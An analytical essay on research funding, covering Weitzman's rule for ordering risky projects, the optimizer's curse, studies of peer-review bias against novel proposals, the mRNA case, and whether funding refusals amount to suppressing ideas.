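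Making many such grants reduces the risk that all of them fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of success and they succeed or fail independently, ten grants have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, and twenty have an 88 percent chance. But if they all depend on the same mistaken theory, twenty grants are no safer than one. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (Savona, Alberini et al., 2023) gives Alzheimer's disease as a field where pooling investments looks difficult, because failure is so likely and there are too few different approaches. It also describes funds that pair risky lead projects with safer backups, much as the health agency might pair B with A. The backups reduce risk but also lower the average return.

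Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for research on the contraceptive pill. He allowed that survivorship bias was possible, since people may remember the successes and forget the failures, but argued that there were too few major philanthropists for these to be a few lucky winners out of thousands. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how many other risky grants the same funders made. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study to find out.

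The funder, Coefficient Giving, has since published some of its own record in *Hits-Based Giving*. In 2017 it began supporting David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins when that was still unproven. Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The disappointments include grants for gene drives, a genetic technique for controlling malaria mosquitoes. Those grants have advanced the science but haven't yet saved any lives. The funder chose these examples, so they can't be used to estimate its success rate.

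Hits-based giving suits exploratory research less well than its name suggests. Coefficient Giving wants clear goals and won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like. It also asks whether the project addresses an enormously important problem. Baker could meet those conditions because he knew what he wanted to build, but someone studying prime numbers out of curiosity would find it much harder.

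### When the probability is a guess

B's place in the order depends on its 10 percent chance of success, which nobody can measure before trying. If the chance is 7 percent, B's threshold falls from 150 to about 86, and B still goes first. At 6 percent the threshold is 50, so B isn't worth running even if A's result is the worse one, 60. At 5 percent the threshold is 0, and the agency shouldn't run B. The decision can therefore depend on whether the chance is 6 or 7 percent, a difference too small for reviewers to judge.

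Mistakes near that line do little harm. If the true chance is 6 percent and the agency runs B first anyway, it loses 1.2 on average compared with running A alone. If the true chance is 1 percent, it loses 12.7. The agency therefore needs reviewers to avoid large errors, which is more reasonable to ask of them than an exact estimate.

This reply gets weaker as the probabilities get smaller. If B's prize were worth 3 million instead of 300, B would go first if its chance of success were above about one in 200,000. An applicant could then make almost any project look worthwhile by describing a big enough prize, and no reviewer could tell whether the project's chance of success was above or below the threshold.

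Some of the uncertainty goes away as funders learn. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that simple thresholds still give the best order for searching the options in a large class of cases where searchers learn the odds as they go. This result is most useful to a funder who will see many similar projects, and least useful for a single attempt at something new.

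It is often better to fund research in stages. Weitzman thought that research that can be abandoned partway was very hard to model, but Beyhaghi and Cai report that later work solved one version of the problem. In that version, the best plan is always to continue the project with the highest threshold at its current stage.

Suppose B's true chance is only 5 percent, but the first 3 of its 15 would pay for a pilot study. The pilot stops the project half the time and never stops one that would have worked, so a project that survives has a 10 percent chance of success. B's threshold rises from 0 to 120, so B goes first again, and the whole plan is worth 72.5 instead of 70, even though the agency's forecast at the start is no better.

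The weak point is assuming that the pilot never rejects a good idea. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their boldest aims after small early tests. Human researchers can make the same mistake, especially if a new method needs years of improvement before it beats an old one.

### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the estimate for the top-ranked project will usually be too high, because overestimated projects are more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest illustration, which the forum page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85.

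Long shots are more likely to disappoint because their estimates are less certain. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them well evidenced and half speculative. The true effects of the two groups had the same average and the same standard deviation, 100 lives. But the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of the choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

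Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the funder would have guessed beforehand. If that guess is zero, the funder multiplies the estimate by

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

This discount multiplies the estimated value of well-evidenced projects by 0.8 and that of speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative project has to look four times as good to rank equally. With it, titotal's simulated funder chose a well-evidenced project 90 percent of the time and was right about 75 percent of the time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a paper its author co-wrote that used the same general approach and was published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

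A discount of 0.2 would cut project B's average payoff from 30 to 6, well below its cost of 15. But titotal's model assumes that the true effects of speculative projects vary no more than those of safe ones, which supporters of hits-based giving deny. If the true effects of speculative projects had a standard deviation of 400, their discount would be 0.8, the same as for the others. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their original figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but they still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

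So the size of the discount depends on how much the true effects of long shots vary, which funders rarely know. As titotal points out, they see only estimates, and the evidence is thinnest for the projects that need the largest correction. A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised rough estimates of impact and probability in *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A commenter on that essay worried especially about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much better known.

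Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism. It suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and calls this a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. That is a good reason to demand a wide margin before funding a long shot, but not to reject every long shot, because B would still go first if its chance of success were 8 percent instead of 10.

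### Projects with different goals

Weitzman's rule gives long shots an advantage only when the funder will use just the best result. If A is a vaccine and B is a new way to predict floods, a success with one doesn't make the other unnecessary. Their net values add up to 70 + 15 = 85, and apart from delay the order makes no difference. If money is short, the funder should compare returns per pound. A returns 8 and B returns 2, so B has to wait behind every project that returns more than 2.

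Most disputes over the urgent-first rule are about projects with different goals. An astronomer can't use Weitzman's result to argue for funding a galaxy survey ahead of flood defences, because the survey isn't another way to prevent floods. The result supports the narrower claim that funders who put an urgent problem first should include some unlikely approaches to it. A panel that ranks flood projects by their average payoff could easily leave those out.

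Real projects often compete only in part. For instance, two vaccines may suit different patients, so doctors would use both. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) considers searches in which prizes other than the best one also count, and notes that it is difficult to say whether any interesting version of the rule still holds.

A better argument for exploratory research may be what it teaches about other projects. Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the rest. If it does, he thought it plausible that a searcher should, other things being equal, start with the box whose contents are most closely tied to the others. A study of how immune cells recognise viruses might produce no vaccine but show which of ten vaccine projects are hopeless. If each project costs 10 and the study rules out four, it saves 40. The funder would need some reason to expect in advance that the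 study would inform the other projects, and Weitzman found no simple rule for how much weight to give that connection.

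## What studies of science funding have found

Weitzman's rule can put a long shot first, but a funder who uses it still has to judge the project's chances, usually by asking other scientists to review proposals. Researchers have tested whether these reviewers mark down unusual ideas and how well their scores predict results. Most of the studies measure *novelty* by looking for new combinations of subjects or sources. Hardly any record whether a project had a foreseeable use. A highly novel project may address an urgent problem, so a penalty for novelty could hurt long shots even at a funder that had never considered the urgent-first rule.

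### Marks for unusual proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment with an American medical school that was inviting proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The school received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact on care, patients or research. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names.

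To measure novelty, a librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers then scored each proposal by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large index of medical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 33 new pairs would score one half.

The expected mark fell by 2.67 points between the least and the most novel proposal, on a scale where the average mark was 5.7. That figure comes from fitting a straight line, but the true pattern was not straight. Extra novelty raised the mark among the more conventional proposals, and most of the fall came from the most novel fifth. An earlier version of the paper by Boudreau and colleagues gives a figure that sounds much milder, finding that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points,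 or about seven places out of 150.

The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to proposals but couldn't control how novel each proposal was. The novel proposals may have been worse in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased against novelty. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing proposals with similar topics, lengths and authors' records, but could do so for only 689 of the 2,130 marks. They still couldn't rule out that very novel research has poorer prospects on average. Even if it does, a low mark could mislead a funder who, like Weitzman's searcher, will use only the best result.

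The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise, because it was random which reviewers were close to a proposal's subject. The reviewers closest to the subject scored proposals about one point lower than those furthest from it, probably because specialists notice more faults. A funder comparing flood defences with number theory could therefore be misled if specialists reviewed one group of proposals and outsiders reviewed the other. Scores also varied greatly between reviewers. Differences between the proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the reviewers explained 19 percent.

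The way panels combine their members' opinions may add to the problem. A proposal with marks of 10, 10, 3 and 3 averages 6.5 and loses to one with four 7s, although half the panel thought it was outstanding. If risky ideas divide reviewers more than safe ones do, a funder who averages marks or waits for everyone to agree will tend to choose the safe ones.

### The European Research Council's choices

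The ERC, whose governing council rejected a special Covid-19 programme in 2020, was created by the European Union in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. That makes it a good place to look for a penalty on risky proposals. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) drew a sample of 10,036 applications from its first seven years and analysed about 8,700 from applicants with recent publications.

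Because they couldn't see the proposals, they measured the novelty of the applicants' earlier papers. A paper counted as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and more novel if the two journals came from distant fields. About 14 percent of applicants had published at least one paper in the top 1 percent for novelty in its field and year, and about 27 percent had at least one in the top 1 percent for citations.

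Suppose an applicant with neither kind of paper has a 10 percent chance of a grant, which is close to the ERC's success rate at the time. The estimates then imply these chances for applicants who are similar in other ways:

| Applicant's earlier papers | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| At least one highly novel, none highly cited | about 7% |
| At least one of each | about 15% |
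| At least one highly cited, none highly novel | about 20% |

Having a highly cited paper helped applicants more than having a highly novel one hurt them. Applicants with novel papers were also more likely to have highly cited ones, which raised their chances, so the raw success rates show no strong overall penalty for novelty. The penalty appears when Veugelers and colleagues compare applicants with similar records. It shrinks when they count the top 5 percent of papers as novel instead of the top 1 percent, so the ERC's panels seem to have penalized mainly scientists whose work was very unusual.

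Each ERC panel had 100 to 200 applications to consider in the first round. According to Science|Business, the researchers thought panels were so overwhelmed that they took shortcuts, and citations are easy to check. Some of the results fit that explanation. Among highly cited applicants, those with novel papers did worse in the first round but not clearly worse in the second, when panels read full proposals. But among applicants without highly cited papers, those with novel papers did clearly worse only in the second round, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

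Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that unusual combinations of journals are only a rough measure of novelty, and that many of these applicants probably work across several fields. She said the ERC already knew that such projects have a slightly lower chance of success and was trying to correct this. It had also stopped judging feasibility in the first round, because that criterion worked against risky projects. Her point about the measure is fair, and a scientist with a novel record may submit a conventional proposal. But the ERC probably would not have changed its procedure if it had seen no problem with caution.

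Leptin also wrote that senior applicants showed no such difference. The 2022 analysis did find a penalty for them, slightly smaller than the one for early-career applicants, though the estimate was less certain. The peer-reviewed version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), still reports an overall penalty, stronger for early-career scientists and for those outside the top institutions. Reinhilde Veugelers sat on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018, so she knows the system well but isn't a complete outsider.

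Studies in other countries have mostly found similar results. In Switzerland, researchers examined 255 applications to Sinergia, a scheme for large, groundbreaking collaborations. They reported in Research Professional News that scientists with a history of novel work were less likely to win grants. A study of more than 18,000 Australian proposals found that those combining more distant fields were less likely to be funded. However, the Swiss and ERC studies use the same measure of novelty, so any fault in it would affect both.

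Japan's results are more mixed. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, reports that papers from competitive grants there were more novel on average than papers from funding that institutions received without competing. This was true of senior and male scientists, but for junior and female scientists competitive funding was associated with less novelty. The Japanese study wasn't designed to show causes, but it suggests that reviewers may accept a strange idea more easily from someone famous than from someone unknown.

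Funding agency staff, like reviewers, can be cautious. The NSF once ran a programme for high-risk research in which its own staff chose the projects without outside review. They regularly spent only a small part of the available money, even though a number of the projects had transformative results.

### Slow recognition of novel papers

*Bias against novelty in science*, an earlier paper by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, the three economists who studied the ERC, examined whether novel research usually comes to nothing, which might justify a panel's caution. It tracked the citations of published papers, more than a million of them according to a summary reposted by Quinn (2016), a university librarian. Novel papers had more citations on average, but while they were more likely than other papers to become highly cited, they were also more likely to end up among the least cited.

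These successes took time. In their first few years, novel papers were less likely to be highly cited, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Much of their recognition came from other fields. A funder who judges scientists by three years of citations will therefore undervalue some whose work later proves most influential. A panel of specialists from the applicant's own field may do the same.

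The comparison covers only published work. If novel projects are more likely to fail without producing a paper, the sample leaves out many of their failures and makes novel research look more successful than it is. Citations also do not show whether a paper helped anyone outside science.

Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, applied an older measure to almost 38 million papers and reproduced the earlier finding that the papers most likely to become influential mix a few unusual combinations of sources with mostly conventional ones. The most promising novel work may therefore be less strange than its defenders suggest, and reviewers who want some connection to established knowledge aren't necessarily being timid.

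### How well scores predict results

The main evidence in reviewers' favour comes from Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH reviewers rank applications against each other, and a lower percentile is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) went with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer patents. The link remained when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar past records, so the scores reflected more than applicants' reputations.

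This finding and those of the studies on novelty can both be true, because Li and Agha could follow only the projects that NIH funded. Any brilliant but peculiar proposal that reviewers turned down wouldn't appear in the data. Among the funded projects, the ones that reviewers liked best could still do better than the rest.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data for only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percent, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If one grant were randomly chosen from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants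 with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

The two analyses address different questions. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each percentile point of better score was associated with about 9.6 more citations, or about 96 for ten points. The errors in predicting a single grant's citations had a standard deviation of roughly 600, so the score predicts very little about any one project. But an agency that funds thousands of projects can benefit from a weak signal, and 96 citations is a lot when half the grants had fewer than 128.

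Even that average may overstate the reviewers' skill, because only the grants in the top 2 percent clearly outperformed those with worse scores. Part of the link between scores and citations may also be due to timing, since recent papers attract more citations and recent grants needed better scores to win funding. Li and Agha adjusted for the year of the grant, but Fang and colleagues couldn't. Reviewers probably recognise a few exceptional proposals and many bad ones, but they seem to learn little from ranking the good ones in between.

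In other studies, reviewers were even less able to predict success. Schweiger and colleagues report that most found a weak link or none between reviewers' scores and later success. In one study of biologists and social scientists, the best of the rejected applicants had more influential papers than an equal number of funded applicants. Applicants spend about 25 to 50 days writing a proposal, so funders and scientists put a great deal of work into a ranking that carries little information near the cut-off.

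This weakness supports the case for giving urgent problems some priority. If reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals will do best, a funder who chooses the urgent ones among them gives up little expected scientific quality. Fang and colleagues suggest that an agency could choose within the top 20 percent at random or according to its own priorities. But a funder could also choose the long shots from that group with as little loss, as long as reviewers haven't already scored them too low to be in it.

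NIH reviewers had at least a slight idea of which projects would lead to patents. This is only weak evidence against Flexner's view that nobody could foresee which work would prove useful, because most NIH projects already have a practical purpose and a patent may come within a few years. Shaw thought people could make short-range forecasts of this kind.

### Longer grants and more freedom

Some funders try to encourage risk by giving scientists more time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports its researchers for seven years and puts less weight on early results than most funders do. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Hughes researchers with similar scientists on NIH grants. According to Veugelers and colleagues, the Hughes group explored more new subjects and produced more hits, but also more flops.

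That mix would suit the health agency that needs only one good vaccine, but the comparison can't show that freedom caused the difference. Hughes may be good at spotting adventurous people who would have taken risks on any grant. Schweiger and colleagues write that such programmes "lead to higher levels of breakthrough innovation", which is a stronger claim than the cautious interpretation in the original study.

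The ERC's grants provide a test of the same idea with more people. They last five years and average about €2 million, so they should give scientists room to experiment. Veugelers and colleagues compared winners with losers before and after they applied, which removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups. Overall, the grants had no clear effect on whether scientists went on to publish highly novel or highly cited papers. The ERC's impressive record of discoveries may therefore come more from picking good scientists than from what the grants let them do.

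Early-career scientists were an exception. Those who won became slightly more likely to publish highly novel work than before, while those who lost in the final round became much less likely to. The losers may have concluded that novel work doesn't win grants. About 37 percent of unsuccessful applicants for the ERC's starting grants apply again, so many of them had a reason to become more cautious. The difference disappears with the looser, 5 percent measure of novelty, so if they did become more cautious, they gave up only the most unusual work.

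Five years is a short time to see the benefits of a five-year grant. Some winners would have spent part of that time setting up their laboratories, and a paper on a new line of research might not have come out before the study ended. So the ERC result is a reason to doubt that longer grants reliably make scientists bolder, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do.

Comparisons between whole countries provide even weaker evidence. Schweiger and colleagues mention a comparison of 17 countries, where those that relied more on competitive grants tended to gain fewer highly cited papers for each increase in spending. The correlation was only −0.3, and the countries differ in too many other ways to conclude that competition was the cause.

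Scientists who work within the funding system are often more certain about its effects than the evidence justifies. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) draws on almost forty years as an applicant and reviewer to argue that competitive funding favours research whose results applicants can promise in advance. He says that proposals that admit their outcome is unknown tend to score badly, and that professional grant writers and AI tools make polished promises easier to produce. His account plausibly explains how the system could penalise exploratory research without anyone intending it, but he offers no new data on how large the penalty is.

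### The mRNA story

Many defenders of long-shot research now cite Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian-born biochemist. In the 1990s she wanted to use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, as a medicine. She repeatedly failed to win grants, and in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that changing one of the molecule's building blocks stopped it from setting off a harmful immune reaction. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna used modified mRNA in their Covid-19 vaccines, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023. Veugelers and colleagues give mRNA vaccines as an example of how cautious funders may delay a breakthrough.

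Karikó wanted to treat disease from the start, so anyone could see what her work would be for, but reviewers apparently doubted that it would succeed. Her case is therefore evidence that funders can be too pessimistic about a long shot with a clear medical purpose. It offers little evidence about how they should treat research with no purpose outside science.

The story also omits people whose equally strange ideas failed. Suppose each rejected long shot would have cost £1 million and each success is worth £500 million. If 3 in 1,000 would have succeeded, each project was worth £1.5 million on average, and funders were wrong to reject them. If only 3 in 10,000 would have succeeded, each was worth £150,000 on average, and funders were right. The public hears the same three success stories in both cases, because few people write books about the failures.

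The missing cases can also make funders look better than they are. Boudreau and colleagues cite research showing that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, along with the line of work behind them. Some of those ideas may have been as good as Karikó's, but the scientists who had them were less stubborn or had to earn a living. Nobody knows how many such ideas there were, so a collection of success stories could exaggerate or understate the value of long shots. The ERC study is better evidence because it sampled losers as well as winners.

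The story also doesn't show how much later the discovery would have come without Karikó. The German company CureVac began developing mRNA medicines in 2000, five years before her discovery with Weissman, so others already believed in the general idea. But CureVac used unmodified mRNA in its Covid-19 vaccine, which was only about 48 percent effective in a large trial in 2021. The dose and newer variants of the virus may explain some of that, but Karikó and Weissman's discovery probably made a real difference. Someone else might have made it a few years later, but the delay would have mattered enormously if it had lasted into 2020.

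It is even harder to say what a grant in 1995 would have changed. Karikó might have found the modification sooner, but a vaccine also needed tiny fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells, and other scientists were still improving these particles years later. The grant might have brought the vaccines forward by several years, or it might have led to an early discovery that had to wait for the particles.

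## Whether refusing money is a way of suppressing ideas

Reviewers repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó's applications for grants to work on mRNA, but nobody forbade the work. Some people would say that the funding system suppressed her idea. On a fairly strict definition, someone *suppresses* an idea by hindering work on it because they don't want people to believe it or to find out whether it is true. Karikó's reviewers seem to have thought that mRNA would fail as a medicine. That may have been a bad mistake, but it wasn't suppression in this sense.

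A funder *refuses* a project when it considers a proposal and turns it down. *Neglect* happens earlier, when nobody asks for the money or nobody reads the request. *Prohibition* stops the work regardless of who pays for it. Humboldt University of Berlin gives the example of civil clauses, which are university rules against military research, and counts them among the restrictions on academic freedom that need a justification. All three can serve to suppress an idea, but they can also be innocent. For example, a government that bans experiments on a dangerous virus usually does so because it fears an accident, not because it objects to the results.

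### The freedom to pursue an idea and a claim on money

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2006), in *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research*, examines three arguments for freedom of research. One, based on personal autonomy, is that people need knowledge to run their own lives, so they must be free to look for it. Wilholt thinks this shows only that nobody should obstruct them, not that it entitles them to public money. Wilholt (2012) points out that public roads also add to everyone's freedom, yet nobody demands freedom for road building.

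American stem cell research shows the difference. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells but didn't ban the research. In November 2004 Californians voted for a law that gave it state support and declared, as Wilholt quotes, "There is hereby established a right to conduct stem cell research." Scientists could already legally do most of this work, so the money probably mattered more to them than the declaration. Bush objected to destroying embryos, not to anything scientists might learn from the cells, so although his restriction slowed the work, it wasn't suppression on the strict definition.

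Although researchers have no claim on the money, some reasons for refusing it are unacceptable. A city doesn't owe any particular applicant a job as a librarian, but it wrongs an applicant if it turns her down because of her religion. In the same way, a ministry suppresses research if it refuses a toxicologist a grant because the study might embarrass a chemical company.

### Who should choose what scientists study

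Shaw reconstructs two arguments that people often use in disputes about scientific freedom. The argument for free science goes like this:

1. The goal of science is to advance basic science, meaning significant knowledge of nature.
2. Basic science advances best when scientists are free to follow their own standards.
3. So science should be free.

The argument for socially directed science has the same form:

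1. The goal of science is to advance applied science, meaning knowledge that people can put to practical use.
2. Applied science advances best when people outside science direct it.
3. So science should be directed.

Supporters of free science often say that knowledge is valuable in itself. Supporters of direction reply that taxpayers pay for science and so should have a say in what it does for them. But people can agree about the goal and still disagree about who should choose the research. Vannevar Bush, who helped shape American science policy after the Second World War, expected progress against heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects. So someone who wants only cures could support free science, and someone who wants only deep theories could support direction if practical problems tend to lead to such theories, as they did for Pasteur. Shaw rejects both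 arguments for long-term research because he thinks its results are too hard to predict.

Even if the argument for free science succeeded, it would show only that a funder who directs research gets less knowledge for the money, which would be wasteful but not suppression. Wilholt's argument from democracy comes closer to supporting the charge of suppression. Citizens need reliable knowledge to judge what a government's decisions will do to them, and they can't produce most of it themselves. They need scientists whom the government can't steer towards convenient results. Those scientists must be free to choose their projects as well as to publish them, since a ministry that can't censor a study of a pesticide could get the same result by making sure that nobody starts it.

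Wilholt thinks this argument is strong but covers only research with foreseeable political relevance. It protects climate science but probably not a map of the stars. The map might turn out to matter politically, but nobody can manipulate the public by refusing to pay for it unless they can foresee that. So the best argument against political control of science does little to protect exploratory research.

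His remaining argument applies to more research. Scientists and officials are bad at predicting which research will succeed, so it is better to let researchers try many approaches. In 1711 the German jurist Nicolas Gundling compared the search for truth to climbing a mountain on which even careful people slip, and asked who would reach the top if the others trampled everyone who stumbled. Wilholt thinks this argument applies best to the choice of methods and is compatible with moderate limits on topics. It is also weak for space science, where so few missions can fly that somebody has to choose among them. Still, it gives a national funder a good reason to avoid closing down whole lines of research.

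The philosopher Philip Kitcher would give the public a larger part in setting priorities. As Hilligardt and Wilholt summarise his view in *Science and Democracy*, science should pursue the questions that well-informed people would choose after hearing one another's views. No such group exists, so he suggests panels of citizens from different parts of society. They would learn the basics of a field and go "behind the scenes" of research before giving their views. Kitcher hopes this would prevent a tyranny of the ignorant.

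Hilligardt and Wilholt doubt that real citizens reason as independently as such proposals tend to assume. They cite evidence that political loyalties affect what people believe about science, even among the well informed. Almost all liberal Democrats in the United States believe that global warming is real, but fewer than half of conservative Republicans do. A majority of a panel could therefore suppress an idea, as a minister could, by voting against a climate study because they dislike its likely answer.

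The German liberal Julius Fröbel suggested in 1846 that majorities should rule "in the realm of ends" and freedom "in the realm of theory". For example, the public would decide that it wants to know about pesticides, and scientists would decide how to find out and what the results mean. This fits Kitcher's and Wilholt's views fairly well, but a majority can avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking the question. In *Scientific freedom*, Wilholt (2010) concludes that an appeal to freedom should start a public debate about the aims of science, not end it.

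### Undone science

Some research never reaches a funding panel. Social scientists use the term *undone science* for research that could help many people but is left unfunded by organised interests such as companies and governments. For example, a company that sells an expensive drug has little reason to test it against a cheap one whose patent has expired. Kitcher complained that far too much research money goes to mild conditions such as acne in patients who can pay, compared with malaria and tuberculosis.

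Most undone science is a result of neglect. Malaria researchers lost out on funding because their patients were poor, and nobody had to object to their ideas. But if a drug company avoids testing its drug because it expects a bad result, it is suppressing an answer. Outsiders will find it hard to tell neglect from suppression, because in both cases there is no rejected proposal to examine.

Undone science complicates the case against the urgent-first rule, because a funder who put urgent problems first would have moved money from acne to malaria. Kitcher and Julian Reiss proposed a similar rule for medicine, under which each disease's share of research money should match its share of the suffering caused by all diseases. Shaw objects that their proposal doesn't account for whether scientists could use the money. A disease that causes 10 percent of the suffering would get 10 percent of the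 budget even if nobody had a promising idea for treating it.

### Four marks of suppression

Funders rarely admit that they want to keep an idea quiet, so other people have to judge from what they do. Four marks seem useful:

1. The refusal targets the content of the idea.
2. One funder controls the field.
3. The funder can foresee that the work will stop for good.
4. The funder gives no reason that the applicant could answer.

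The first mark needs to be applied carefully, because all reviewers judge content. A panel rejects a perpetual-motion machine, for example, because the machine contradicts well-tested physics. But if the funder would have paid for an equally good study that was likely to support the opposite conclusion, it probably refused the proposed study because of its likely conclusion.

None of these marks is enough by itself to show suppression. A country's only funder of polar research controls the field, but it isn't suppressing anything when it chooses one ice core over another. A funder that picks among good proposals by lottery gives the losers no reason they could answer, but it doesn't oppose their ideas. Targeting particular content and giving no reasons are evidence of a bad motive, while control of the field and permanence affect how much harm a refusal does. A tobacco company that stops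 paying for a cancer study because it fears the results is trying to suppress them, even if a government then pays for the study. A national funder with no such motive could do more harm by accident.

A funder's motive for refusing money is harder to judge when its budget is tight. In the mid-2000s NASA halted the Deep Space Climate Observatory, an almost finished satellite that would have measured how much sunlight the Earth reflects, a disputed quantity in climate science. NASA said the launch would cost too much, and it was cancelling many other science missions at the time. Wilholt suspected political influence, because the Bush administration had a record of suppressing evidence on climate change and the mission had been a favourite of Al Gore's. Both explanations fit the known facts. The satellite finally flew in 2015, but scientists had lost years of measurements.

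NASA also cut science missions to pay for Bush's plan to send people to the Moon and Mars. Its head, Michael Griffin, told scientists who would rather study the atmosphere that "the people who run the country have decided" on the Moon. The scientists had reason to be annoyed, but choosing to fund Moon missions instead of their research doesn't necessarily mean the government was hiding anything about the atmosphere.

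The table applies the marks to four cases:

| Case | Targets content? | One funder in control? | Foreseen and permanent? | No reason the applicant could answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary rejected grant | No | Sometimes | No | Usually there is one |
| A strict urgent-first rule at the only national funder | The subject, but no particular conclusion | Yes | Yes | Nearly: the applicant can only change subject |
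| The same rule at one foundation among many | The subject, but no particular conclusion | No | No, because others can pay | Nearly, but the applicant can go elsewhere |
| The US executive order of August 2025 | Partly | Largely | Foreseen, but a later president can revoke it | The order doesn't require one |

### One refusal and a rule that always refuses

The usual reply to the charge of suppression is that money is scarce, so funders must always refuse someone. This fully justifies an ordinary rejection. If reviewers say that a trial has too few patients, the applicant can recruit more and try again. If an astronomer's good proposal has a 20 percent chance each time, roughly the British success rate that Kell reported, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one grant. The real chance is lower because reviewers who dislike an idea once will often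 dislike it again, as Karikó found, but better evidence can raise it.

If the only funder always puts urgent proposals first, and those proposals use up the budget every year, the astronomer will never get money, however often they apply and however good their evidence about galaxies becomes. Scarcity explains why the funder can't support everyone, but not why the same people must lose every year. The funder could occasionally support astronomers without spending more.

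A defender of the rule might answer that funders often exclude whole subjects, and that no one accuses a cancer charity of suppressing astronomy for refusing to fund galaxy surveys. But the charity isn't responsible for astronomy, and astronomers can apply elsewhere. Suppose ten foundations each have a 20 percent success rate, and one adopts the rule. For an astronomer who applies to all ten, the chance of a grant falls from 89 percent to 87 percent. If all ten adopt it, the chance falls to zero, even though no single foundation controls the field. The second mark should therefore cover several funders who follow the same rule, as well as a single funder with no rivals.

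The rule isn't suppression under the strict definition, even when a country's only research funder applies it, because that funder would turn down a number theorist whether the conjecture was likely to prove true or false. Critics who call the rule suppression are probably wrong about the motive. But they are right that whole fields could disappear, and officials who know that urgent problems never run out can't call that result an accident.

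Strict priority also makes real suppression easier to hide. An official who dislikes what a climate study is likely to find can block it just by classifying it as "not urgent", whatever its scientific merit. The officials who applied the Mansfield Amendment had similar freedom to decide what was relevant to the military. With weighted priority, an unfair label lowers a project's score, but an excellent project might still be funded.

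### The American order of August 2025

President Trump's executive order on grants, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), calls for projects to advance his priorities and directs senior political appointees to review grants using "their independent judgment". Agencies may still ask scientists to review proposals, but appointees must treat their recommendations as advice and may not "routinely defer" to them. The American Educational Research Association called this an unprecedented attack on peer review in *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority* (2025).

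The requirement to advance the president's priorities can be a fairly ordinary way to direct research. An elected government may prefer cancer research to astronomy, and supporters of directed science would expect that preference to affect funding. The order also calls for agencies to support a mix of researchers, some likely to produce immediate results and others with the potential for longer-term breakthroughs, so exploratory research could in principle do better under it than under a strict rule that urgent problems come first.

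Other provisions target particular views. Grants may not promote "the notion that sex is a chosen or mutable characteristic", or initiatives that "promote anti-American values". The first ban fails the test of the opposite conclusion, because the order has no matching ban on promoting the view that sex is fixed. "Anti-American values" is vague enough for an appointee to use it against almost any historian who criticises the United States.

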